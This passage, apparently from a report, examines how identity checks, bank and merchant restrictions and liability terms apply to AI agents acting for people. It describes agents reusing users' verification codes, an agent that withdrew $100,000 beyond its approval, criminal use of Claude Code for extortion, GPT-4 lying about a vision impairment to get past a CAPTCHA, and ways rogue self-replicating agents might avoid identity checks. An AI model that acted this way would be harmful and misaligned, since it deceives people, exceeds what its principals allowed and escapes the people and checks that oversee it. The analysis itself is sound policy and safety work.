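The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but not customer identification for cloud services. The list covers only the most important planned actions, so the omission doesn't mean the department has withdrawn the proposal. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis, which consisted of two executive orders from 2021 and 2023. When President Trump (2026) extended the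 national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in March, his notice listed both orders and marked the 2023 one as revoked, but not the 2021 one, which concerns foreign customers of cloud providers.

In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule meant to stop companies from renting, through data centres in third countries, chips that the United States would not let them import (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose parent company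 is headquartered in one of those countries.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which are common in AI work. Joan's eight processors would be about one per cent of the threshold.

This rule does make companies ask about customers. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, says that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves any of the restricted companies, and that the data centre should check its own customers. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a violation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

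WilmerHale adds that the checks may have to go beyond the data centre's immediate customer, because the rule also covers a permitted company that rents processors to train a model for a restricted one. Such checks come closer than a bank's opening check to addressing the question agents raise, which is who benefits from an account in somebody else's name. But the rule sorts companies by where they are headquartered. If an American company's agent rents servers for a purpose the company never approved, none of the answers on the supplier's form change.

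The rule may also change. The bureau is taking comments until January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote access.

### What a phone number proves

Joan's phone number is an account with her operator, and an agent with access to it might place calls and send texts at her expense. Recipients see her number, which may be enough to persuade a client to pick up or to trust a message about a late invoice. The number is more important, though, for receiving codes from other companies.

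When Joan signs up for a delivery service, the service generates a random code, stores it for a few minutes and texts it to her number. She types the code into the sign-up page, and the service checks it against the stored one. A match shows that whoever is signing up could read messages to that number at that moment. Services accept this as modest evidence of a real customer, partly because phone numbers cost money and most people have only one or two. They use the same method to confirm logins and reset forgotten passwords.

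The agent only has to see the message to use the code in it. Many phones copy text messages to their owner's computer, so an agent that controls the computer may be able to read a code there without access to the phone. Many services also send codes and password-reset links by email, and some agents, including Muse, can connect to a user's email. If Joan gave an agent access to her email so that it could answer clients, she may also have given it a way into every account that lets her reset a password by email.

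Suppose the agent can read Joan Pruitt's texts and emails and has her debit card number. If it tries to open an account with a second cloud provider that asks for the same three things as the first, it can supply all of them. The details are genuine and belong to someone with a good payment record. The second provider then has an account in her name, and she may not learn of it until she sees her card statement.

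Formal identity proofing also uses codes. Under NIST's guidelines, Joan's phone account counts as weak evidence, and an applicant can show control of some kinds of evidence by returning a code that the service sends. An agent that reads Joan's messages could return the code as easily as she could. The middle level of assurance also requires stronger evidence, so access to her messages would not be enough at that level.

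The guidelines also class login codes sent over the phone network, including by text message, as a restricted method, and a service that uses them must offer its users an alternative. The main worry is that a criminal may intercept a message or persuade an operator to move a number to a different SIM card. An agent with permission to read the messages creates the same weakness without any crime, since a code is useful as evidence only if the account holder alone can see it.

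How much a phone number reveals about its owner also depends on where she got it. Germany has required an identity check for prepaid SIM cards since 2017, so a German number can normally be traced to an identity document. Joan's operator looked at her licence in its shop in 2014. A company that sends her a code usually doesn't see these records and learns only that the number works and that somebody read the message.

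An agent that can read every incoming message still faces several limits. Many services restrict how many accounts can share a number, and some reject numbers that work only over the internet. Operators block lines that send large volumes of spam. A growing number of services have replaced codes with passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a device typically releases only after a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. If Joan's passkey is on her phone, the agent has no code to copy and must wait for her to approve the login there.

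Joan can cut off an agent's access to her messages in a minute or two, but the accounts it has already opened with her codes stay open. To close them, she must find out which companies they are with, and the confirmation texts may be her only list, if the agent has not deleted them.

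## What banks and merchants still refuse

Joan's bank checked her driving licence in 2019, so an agent that logs in with her password doesn't have to show it again. The bank can still accept Joan as a customer but refuse to deal with software acting for her, or let the software read her balance but not transfer her money. In October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched its personal agent Muse, several of the largest US financial companies announced such restrictions.

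### The October restrictions

JPMorgan Chase was the first to refuse. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. He named Muse and a rival called Instinct, according to an update from the law firm Hunton (2026). A spokeswoman added that third parties may not obtain customers' credentials and log in for them "because it is not safe", as Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports.

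An agent can still read some JPMorgan data, such as a balance, through Plaid (a company that connects apps to bank accounts) or a similar connector. The agent cannot send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for allowing either, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* explains that customers who connect an app to a Chase account may now have to choose whether to share their data for six months, a year or indefinitely.

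Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets, followed a day later. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was "blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients", according to Pan (2026) in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*. Schwab is using the Model Context Protocol to build its own connections for outside agents. Agents could use these to look up balances and investment research, but not to move money.

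Wurster put the number of blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Hunton puts it at 10 to 20 a week. Both figures are small for a company of Schwab's size, but they include only the attempts Schwab noticed.

Citi said on 16 October that it does not let outside agents log in to a customer's account or make transactions on its digital platforms. It does allow limited, read-only access through certain open-banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's permission.

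Wells Fargo, by contrast, lets customers use an outside agent at their own risk under terms that took effect on 24 November, though the bank may limit or end the agent's access at any time. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), an article from another law firm, lists Wells Fargo among the banks that block agents, but the bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), only reserves the right to block certain tools.

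Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although a spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its systems, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works with AI companies to ensure a human authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. If it succeeds, a customer's agent could prepare a payment and leave the last step to her, much as ChatGPT Wallet does at a shop's checkout.

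### Amazon and other merchants

Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS. Meta says Muse keeps passwords in a vault where the model cannot read them. Both statements could be true, since a vault stores credentials. Amazon may not want Meta to hold its customers' passwords at all.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing private customer accounts. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it broke a federal computer-hacking law, according to NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools*.

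The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. To win under the hacking law, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity itself intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user was accessing Amazon's servers, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. They also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can still continue in the lower court.

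The decision lifted a court order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon still maintains that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use, and it can try to block them by technical means. It is also unclear whether the court's reasoning would protect Meta. Muse runs on Meta's computers and keeps working after the user closes the app, so Amazon could argue that Meta, rather than the user, is accessing its site. Meta could answer that the user still chose the task.

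Delta and Yelp have also shut out agents, according to Hunton, and TheBlaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) adds Kohl's and United Airlines. Target instead changed its customer agreement to treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Whether Joan's agent can buy her printer toner may therefore depend more on the shop than on anything her bank knows about her. Amazon might refuse the agent but accept the same card from Joan.

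### How a company recognises an agent

A company can block only the agents it recognises. Hunton says a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. But a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents, according to Gulf News.

The two descriptions may refer to different agents. Muse would use the same password as Joan, but it works from a data centre, so its network address might reveal that an agent is logging in. An agent running on Joan's laptop would connect from her home, perhaps in her usual browser. Jones Walker warns that many agents are hard to detect because they run in browsers stripped of identifying information, and some may imitate human typing and clicking.

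Banks have missed some agents at the login page. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that in October banks detected agents already active inside customers' accounts. Schwab's count of only a few dozen blocked attempts a week is therefore hard to interpret. Americans downloaded Muse 2.5 million times between 8 and 19 September, according to figures Jones Walker takes from American Banker, a trade publication. Schwab's count may be low because few of its clients have tried to connect an agent, or because many of their agents got in unnoticed.

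Companies could avoid this guesswork if agents identified themselves. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require an agent to identify itself at all times, label all its traffic and answer truthfully when anyone asks whether it is human. The last requirement could also matter on the phone, since some agents have reportedly contacted banks' call centres.

Web Bot Auth labels an agent's requests with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key and signs the requests with the matching private key. A website then checks each signature against the published key. No one can produce a valid signature without the private key, so the method helps against what Hunton calls agent impersonation, in which malicious bots pose as legitimate agents. But the signature identifies the operator, not the customer.

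Other schemes are also meant to link an agent to the customer it acts for. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. KYAPay's "Know Your Agent" tokens would include the verified identity behind the agent. Both descriptions come from the developers, and a bank would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

All of these labels depend on the operator's cooperation. A missing signature doesn't show whether Joan or an agent sent a request, because her ordinary browser doesn't sign requests either. Operators also have little reason to label an agent if the bank will then block it. They would have more reason if the bank gave labelled agents some useful access, even if only to read balances.

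A bank can instead ask for proof that the customer is present when the agent tries something risky. Wells Fargo's November terms cover biometric authentication, trusted devices and approvals in the bank's app. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) lets the bank require particular identity checks to open an account or make transactions. The bank may also hold a transfer for fraud review and contact the customer about it.

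If Joan's agent fills in a form to wire $8,000 to a new supplier, the bank may text her a code or require her fingerprint. An agent that reads her messages can enter the code itself, but it has to wait for Joan to provide the fingerprint. Hunton says that sharing credentials "defeats multi-factor authentication by design". That is true of codes that the agent can read or Joan passes on, but too strong for a fingerprint check.

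Some companies use a liveness test, which looks for signs that the camera is showing a person who is present, not a photograph or recording. The FBI said that infrastructure it seized from North Korean hackers held more than 900 webcam recordings of past victims. The hackers used the recordings to persuade the victims' friends and colleagues to install malware. Jones Walker considers this a threat to banks' video checks. That seems plausible, but the recordings deceived people on calls, so they are only indirect evidence that recordings could fool liveness software.

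The same article mentions an agent that, without the customer's full approval, changed the password on a customer's account, changed which accounts it could transfer money from, and then withdrew $100,000. If the story is accurate, any extra checks the bank used did not stop the agent. But the story is second-hand and does not name the bank or the customer. The Reuters and Axios reports in October included no confirmed losses.

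### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Some agents will get past a bank's blocks, so banks have also changed their terms to say who bears the loss. In its agreement of 18 March 2026, JPMorgan Chase told customers that anyone who lets an agent use their login authorises whatever it does. The bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own and does not have to check whether the agent had permission. The customer is responsible even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or does more than the customer allowed.

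The bank has since revised the agreement. A version that took effect on 27 October bars third parties, including AI tools, from using customers' login details, according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Hunton describes another version, effective 1 January 2027, under which a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. The bank already had this rule in March.

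If Joan banks with Chase and tells her agent to pay a supplier $450, but it pays $4,500, the payment counts as hers under these terms. She was supposed to monitor the agent, and the bank had no duty to ask whether the larger amount made sense. If she says she withdrew the agent's permission the day before, the bank can ask her to show the revocation.

According to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid, Wells Fargo similarly requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof and show it on request, and holds them responsible until they have told the bank. A spokesperson explained that the bank can't always see when customers grant or withdraw an agent's authority, because they can do so outside its systems. For example, Joan's bank would not see her delete a password from an agent's vault.

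Proof that a customer revoked an agent's access may not settle every dispute. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that she had told the agent to stop but it carried on. If Joan had shared her password with the agent, she would do best to change it and call the bank. Hunton advises banks to prepare for such calls by recording the agent's name and provider, and by being able to replace the customer's credentials and reset her registered devices on request.

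Citi changed its terms in November, and its customers are now responsible even if the agent is hacked, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The article adds that PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Citi's new terms do not apply to AI tools the bank provides.

Wells Fargo already has a more precise arrangement for people. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement*, a customer can appoint a delegate, who gets a separate username and password. Some users can only view an account, while others can make transactions. The customer is responsible for a delegate's transactions until she tells the bank that the delegate no longer has authority and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act.

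So if Joan had an account there and hired a human assistant, the bank could see which of them had made a payment, and could cut off the assistant without suspending Joan's login. An agent that uses her password has no separate login for the bank to suspend. Joan is responsible for the payments in both cases.

A contract cannot settle liability entirely. Regulation E, a federal rule, assigns responsibility for unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and a bank's warning does not automatically override such protections. The law firm Jones Walker points out that the rule was written on the assumption that a "person" would carry out the transaction. The firm thinks it is often hard to say who is legally responsible when an agent exceeds its authority, even if the customer "authorized" the agent.

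In Joan's case, the bank would argue that she gave the agent her login, while Joan would argue that she authorised $450, not $4,500. The industry source who spoke to Reuters warned that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared her login voluntarily. According to Hunton, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

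### Security or cheap deposits

The banks say they are protecting customers. Their concerns include prompt injection, phishing with fake agents, and agents that exceed a customer's instructions, according to Hunton. These risks would justify caution even if every customer were honest.

But banks also have money at stake. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, warned in September that agents could automatically move households' cash to wherever it earned the most. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. If Joan kept $20,000 in checking for a year, she would earn $20, compared with $660 to $1,000 in one of those online accounts. Banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, and Hunton cites an estimate that such transfers could cost them $47 billion a year.

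Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called this fear "completely overdone", according to Pan. He argued that high-rate accounts have long existed and that customers can easily move their money online. But he doesn't quite address Sløk's worry, which is about customers who could move their money but never get round to it. An agent could do it for them every time rates changed. Wells Fargo did not impose an outright block, which is consistent with Scharf's view.

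JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, The Paypers reports. The bank evidently accepts automated transfers when it runs the software, perhaps because it can test and control its own tool, or because it can keep the money from going to a competitor.

Merchants' reasons for blocking agents are also hard to interpret. Amazon has no deposits to protect and still blocks them, which suggests that security concerns are real. But Amazon also earns money from advertising, and Perplexity mocked Amazon's lawsuit by saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads.

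The two motives would lead to different policies if banks let approved agents make payments. A bank concerned only about security could let an agent with a spending limit transfer money to Joan's savings account at another bank. A bank protecting its deposits might let the same agent pay her electricity bill but block that transfer. JPMorgan and Citi currently block approved connectors from doing either, so their restrictions don't show which motive matters more.

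David Sacks, an investor, has argued that banks should support agents that act at a customer's direction. His example is American Express, which Muse users can connect to through an authorised link that makes access easy to grant, limit and revoke. He considers read-only access a sensible interim step and says banks should approach full access with customers' credentials carefully, according to TheBlaze. Schwab is building something close to that interim step, but has announced no plan to go beyond read-only access.

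In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a federal open-banking rule that would require banks to share account data, free of charge, with customers and the third parties they authorise. The bureau wanted to move the industry away from apps that log in with customers' passwords. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The compliance date for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

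The bureau is reconsidering the rule, and in August 2026 sent a new proposal to the White House budget office for review. Hunton lists the open issues as whether banks may charge fees, who counts as a customer's authorised representative, and how to balance customer choice against privacy and security. If the new rule confirms a controlled channel and allows reasonable fees, banks would have more reason to send agents through it. JPMorganChase already has a paid arrangement of this kind with Plaid. The two companies announced that their renewed data agreement "includes a pricing structure".

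Even a strong version of the rule might not help an agent pay bills, because the 2024 rule was about access to data.

### What an agent can do with each kind of access

The table below compares an agent with no customer credentials, an agent using a customer's ordinary login, and an agent using a channel the company has approved. "Unknown" means no published source settles the matter. Where a bank's approved channel is read-only, the table lists any change to the account as refused.

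| Action | No credentials | Shared login | Approved agent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | No; online banking requires a login | JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi block agents they detect; Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's risk | Yes at JPMorgan and Citi, through certain connectors; Schwab is building its own |
| Buy goods | Unknown | Amazon blocks Muse and prohibits other unauthorised agents; Target treats the purchase as the customer's | Yes through ChatGPT Wallet, if the customer approves and the bank and shop accept |
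| Send money | No; online banking requires a login | Same as for reading a balance, and a bank may also demand a step-up check | No at JPMorgan and Citi; Schwab plans to exclude it |
| Open an account | Not at a bank under the agent's own name | Unknown; JPMorgan may require a further identity check | No through JPMorgan's and Citi's read-only channels; unknown elsewhere |
| Raise a limit | Unknown | Unknown | No through JPMorgan's and Citi's read-only channels; unknown elsewhere |
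| Change a payee | Unknown | Unknown; Hunton lists it among banks' fraud concerns | No through JPMorgan's and Citi's read-only channels; unknown elsewhere |

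## When a person directs or helps the agent

The fingerprint check at Joan Pruitt's bank protects her if the agent is doing something she never asked for. It doesn't stop the agent if she has told it to defraud her clients, because she will provide the fingerprint herself.

Tests of whether agents can pass KYC checks may therefore be a poor guide to misuse, the threat model in which a person directs an agent to do harm. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

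1. A person who wants to misuse an agent already has an identity that passes, or can obtain one in the ways that such people used before agents existed.
2. The agent needs only the access that this identity opens.
3. An agent's failure at a KYC check therefore says little about how much it can help that person.

### Identities that already pass

Many people who might misuse an agent could satisfy the first premise with their own driving licence. Joan's bank identified her in 2019, but it could not have known from that check what she would want to do in 2026. The harder cases are people who are afraid to use their own names, or who would fail an identity check under them.

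North Korean technology workers are in the second group, because international sanctions keep them from applying honestly to Western companies. An article in the AI Incident Database describes teams, often living in Russia or China, that use stolen identities and generative AI to create fake LinkedIn profiles. According to CoinGeek, the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in one year of North Korean operatives getting remote software jobs by fraud. That was a 220% increase, which implies about 100 cases the year before, though some of the increase may come from companies looking harder.

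Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of these workers used the company's AI model, Claude. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their activity, general programming 26% and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of their use appeared to be for jobs they already had. They seemed unable to write code or send a professional email without help. Earlier North Korean workers had trained for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many the government could send abroad.

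The scheme existed before AI could do much for it, but it was short of skilled labour, which Claude supplied. An evaluation that tested only whether Claude could pass an employer's identity check would have missed most of its contribution. Anthropic may overstate how little the operators could do themselves, since it sees only the tasks they brought to Claude. Claude also contributed to the false identities by helping the operators invent career histories.

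People sold false or borrowed accounts before there were AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research on underground merchants who had registered 10% to 20% of all the Twitter accounts later flagged as spam. The merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months.

Prices give a rough idea of how much each kind of check hinders people. Mehta and Deshkumar studied listings on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people. One poster offered $12 to $15 each for up to 100 new email accounts with internet phone numbers. A separate listing offered $150 for a verified account at a US financial platform. These are only a few advertised prices, and perhaps nobody paid them. But a tenfold difference is what one would expect if premise 1 holds easily for accounts with light checks and less easily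 for bank accounts.

### What the agent needs from the person

Anthropic's report also describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into computer networks and extort their owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal supplied the access to Claude and gave it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code looked for weak points, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and worked out how much to demand, none of which required a legal identity. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

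An intrusion with less human involvement failed at the last step. The security firm Sysdig described an agent that broke into a live system, encrypted a database and left a ransom note without a person typing commands. Trend Micro notes that the agent did not save the encryption key and gave a placeholder instead of a payment address, so the victim could not have paid. A human partner could have quickly supplied a working address. Creating a Bitcoin address needs no identity check, so the failure was the agent's own mistake. The check usually comes later, when somebody exchanges the ransom for dollars, and a human partner could handle that too.

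Premise 2 needs one amendment, because the agent also needs the person to remain available for step-up checks. Joan wants the fraud to succeed, so she will normally stay available.

An agent's failure on a KYC test is weak evidence about how useful it would be to a misuser who already has an identity. Passing with an invented identity is stronger evidence, because the agent could then give that misuser identities he would otherwise have to buy. Anthropic reports that criminals already use AI to build services that produce synthetic identities.

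### Traced, frozen and counted

The argument is weakest here because identity checks do more than admit or reject people. An account in Joan's own name gives the police a lead. The bank can freeze it, and she can hold only so many before somebody notices. She may pass every check and then give up on the fraud because the bank now knows who she is. An agent's KYC score does not measure this deterrent effect.

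Some misusers work hard to avoid such exposure. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026 an attack tool sent the decoy its complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. The model was supposed to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

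The operators had supplied the goal, about 74 tools, and wording meant to override the model's safety training, but not the model itself. Their software looks for AI systems that owners have left open, or uses stolen keys, so that someone else pays for the computing. Symantec's researchers say this also keeps the operators anonymous and lets them avoid bans by providers. Anonymity and avoiding bans would matter little to people willing to use accounts in their own names.

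The instructions the honeypot captured are better evidence than its request count. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but most were reconnaissance, such as checks on which models were available, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims the tool compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Any machine on the open internet attracts a lot of automated traffic. A similar decoy in Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* received more than 113,000 requests in a month, and only 23% of them were attempts to find or exploit AI systems.

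An older experiment tested traceability more directly. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately published one of its own Amazon cloud keys. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that within minutes someone was using it to run a sexual chat service. Over two days the key was used to make more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models, which accounted for most of a $3,500 bill. Permiso had turned on logging for every prompt. It found that resellers of stolen keys had begun to check for such logging, and that some avoided accounts that had it.

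Amazon's response shows that freezing an account can stop some kinds of misuse and miss others. Its systems detected the published key and restricted it, so nobody could use it to create accounts or start new cloud resources. But the restrictions did not cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, and the chat service kept running. Amazon added Bedrock to the restrictions after the journalist asked about the case.

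The risk of being identified deters some misusers, but it also leads them to use other people's accounts, where the name on record is the victim's. For access to AI models, this may even save them money. One marketplace sells stolen access at a discount of 40% to 60%, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. But at the RentAHuman prices, using a verified financial account in someone else's name costs more than using one's own.

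### One person with many accounts

The deterrent acts on the person, as it did before there were agents. If fear of prison stopped Joan from defrauding her clients in 2019, it can still stop her when an agent offers to do the paperwork. What the agent adds depends on whether it loosens any of the limits on her.

An agent probably lets a fraudster run more accounts in the time she has. Suppose she controls 40 accounts, and each needs half an hour of believable activity a day. That makes 20 hours of work a day, too much for one person. If an agent handles everything except the checks that need a human, and those take two minutes a day per account, her share falls to 80 minutes a day.

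The evidence for this effect is suggestive. Anthropic judges that each North Korean operator can "likely" hold several jobs at once with AI's help, but does not say how many did. The extortion case, in which one criminal had at least 17 possible victims, also suggests this effect.

Agents don't change the limit on identities. In 400 minutes a day, the same fraudster could manage 200 accounts, but he would first have to get 160 more. At $150 each, they would cost $24,000, assuming he found enough willing sellers. Before agents, he might have run out of time long before he ran out of identities. Once agents save him that time, identities are the scarcer resource, and a check that makes them harder to get may limit a large fraud more than it used to. The same check does nothing to stop a fraud that needs only one account.

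Running many accounts also gives companies more to notice. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic could make the connection without a passport because the group was using internet addresses and domains that other security researchers had already linked to it. An agent that manages 200 accounts from one data centre could leave similar evidence unless its operator takes care to hide it.

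### Identity checks on the users of AI models

AI developers can also address misuse by verifying the identity of the person using the model. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing such checks "for a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to access certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. The stated purposes include preventing abuse and enforcing usage policies.

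An individual has to show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, screenshots and digital driving licences do not count. Someone who signs up on behalf of an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number.

Joan would pass the check, as she did at the bank, but it could make a later ban much harder to escape if Anthropic compares new applicants with people it has already banned. A banned user can get a new email address in minutes, but a new passport is much harder to get. The records also make users traceable. A separate company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic says it will disclose identity data where a valid legal process requires it.

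This barrier has the same weakness as the others, because a misuser can avoid the check with a stolen key, like the one taken from METR, or with access bought from a reseller. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without opening an account with the developer. A large model needs more computing power than most people own, so a misuser might have to rent servers and go through any checks the cloud provider makes.

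Still, a developer's check is aimed at the right party. It is meant to make misuse harder for the person directing the agent, whereas a test of the agent's own KYC skills is designed as if no one were directing it.

### People who do not know what they are helping with

The stranger who offers Joan $50 to open a cloud account is counting on her not to ask many questions, and an agent could make the same offer. The best-known example of an agent recruiting someone comes from early tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (which later became METR), gives the full exchange.

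The agent had to get a person to open an account for it at a company that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. It offered $20 on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and a worker opened the account that evening. When the agent tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher then hinted that the worker could solve it. The worker solved one puzzle, then asked, apparently half-jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. The agent claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it had expired by the time the agent submitted the answer.

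The evaluators had supplied nearly everything that depended on an identity, including the TaskRabbit account, a phone number and a debit card with a balance of $250. A researcher also typed and clicked for the agent. The agent did deceive a person into helping it past a check, but that check was designed to detect software, not to verify identity. Asking someone to hold up a driving licence to a camera is a much larger favour than asking them to read a blurry picture.

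RentAHuman makes such requests easier to send. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count, and that the hiring agent usually works for the company or developer that connected it. Many of the jobs are innocent. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

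Other listings come closer to Joan's $50. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings in February, 99 of which came through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so their use does not prove that an agent wrote the listings. Five of the 99 offered a few dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who registered with a financial or cryptocurrency platform and completed its KYC check. The posters probably wanted the platforms' referral bonuses, and the workers may have kept the accounts. Thirty-five people applied for the job that paid $150 for a verified financial account, though some must have guessed the purpose was dishonest.

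Workers had little chance of finding out who was hiring them. The website labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel. Even a worker who correctly suspected an agent would not have learned how the account would be used.

Few of these offers seem to have led to a hire. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share of advertised places filled at 0.8%, but that may understate how much work people did. One applicant for a job following an Instagram page followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster got the work without accepting the application or paying, so no hire was recorded.

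Regular users of the website might not find a request for personal details odd. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 listings from the end of May and found that 30.9% required something that identified the worker, and 24.4% required the worker to use or verify an outside account. Neither figure is a count of passport requests, since a listing that required workers to post from a personal account would fall under the second. Only 72 listings came from posters labelled as agents or bots, and those labels are unreliable. But people used to proving their identity for small jobs may be slower to notice a request that should worry them.

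The marketplace could block some of these jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly. They expect that a careful poster could get round the rules by rewording the advertisement.

An agent that finds a helper can still count on less cooperation than one whose principal shares its aim. If the cloud provider later asks for a face scan, the agent has to find the woman who verified the account and persuade her to do it. She may only want another $50, or she may have begun to wonder why a market-research firm needs so many servers.

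## Agents without a willing principal

An autonomous rogue agent pursues goals that no principal has approved, and no person is willing to help it. If a service asks for a face scan, the agent has nobody to turn to, whereas an agent using a cloud account that a stranger verified for $50 can at least ask the stranger, who may refuse. Identity checks do little when someone can pass them on an agent's behalf, so they probably matter mainly for rogue agents that have no accounts to use. In the best-documented cases so far, however, the rogue agents already had access to what they used, or found it.

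### No person at all

Suppose a copy of Joan's invoice agent is running on a server she doesn't know about, and it can no longer use any of her accounts. It needs a computer to run on, access to a language model, and money to pay for both. No US bank can open an account in the agent's name, so the agent would have to forge an identity, steal one, or persuade somebody to lend theirs.

An agent without a willing principal could also look for services that ask for less proof of identity. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers how agents might copy themselves and keep running with no human in charge. It notes that several companies offer free hosting, which is slow but good enough for an agent whose model runs elsewhere. Developers were also testing agents that fund themselves through odd jobs, prediction markets or new cryptocurrency tokens. Many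 of these attempts failed, and some succeeded. The author warns that hype about them is very hard to separate from fact, partly because people sell guides to making money with agents.

An agent that runs on free hosting and a little cryptocurrency avoids identity checks by staying small. Growing is harder because large cloud providers usually require a payment card and keep new accounts on low quotas.

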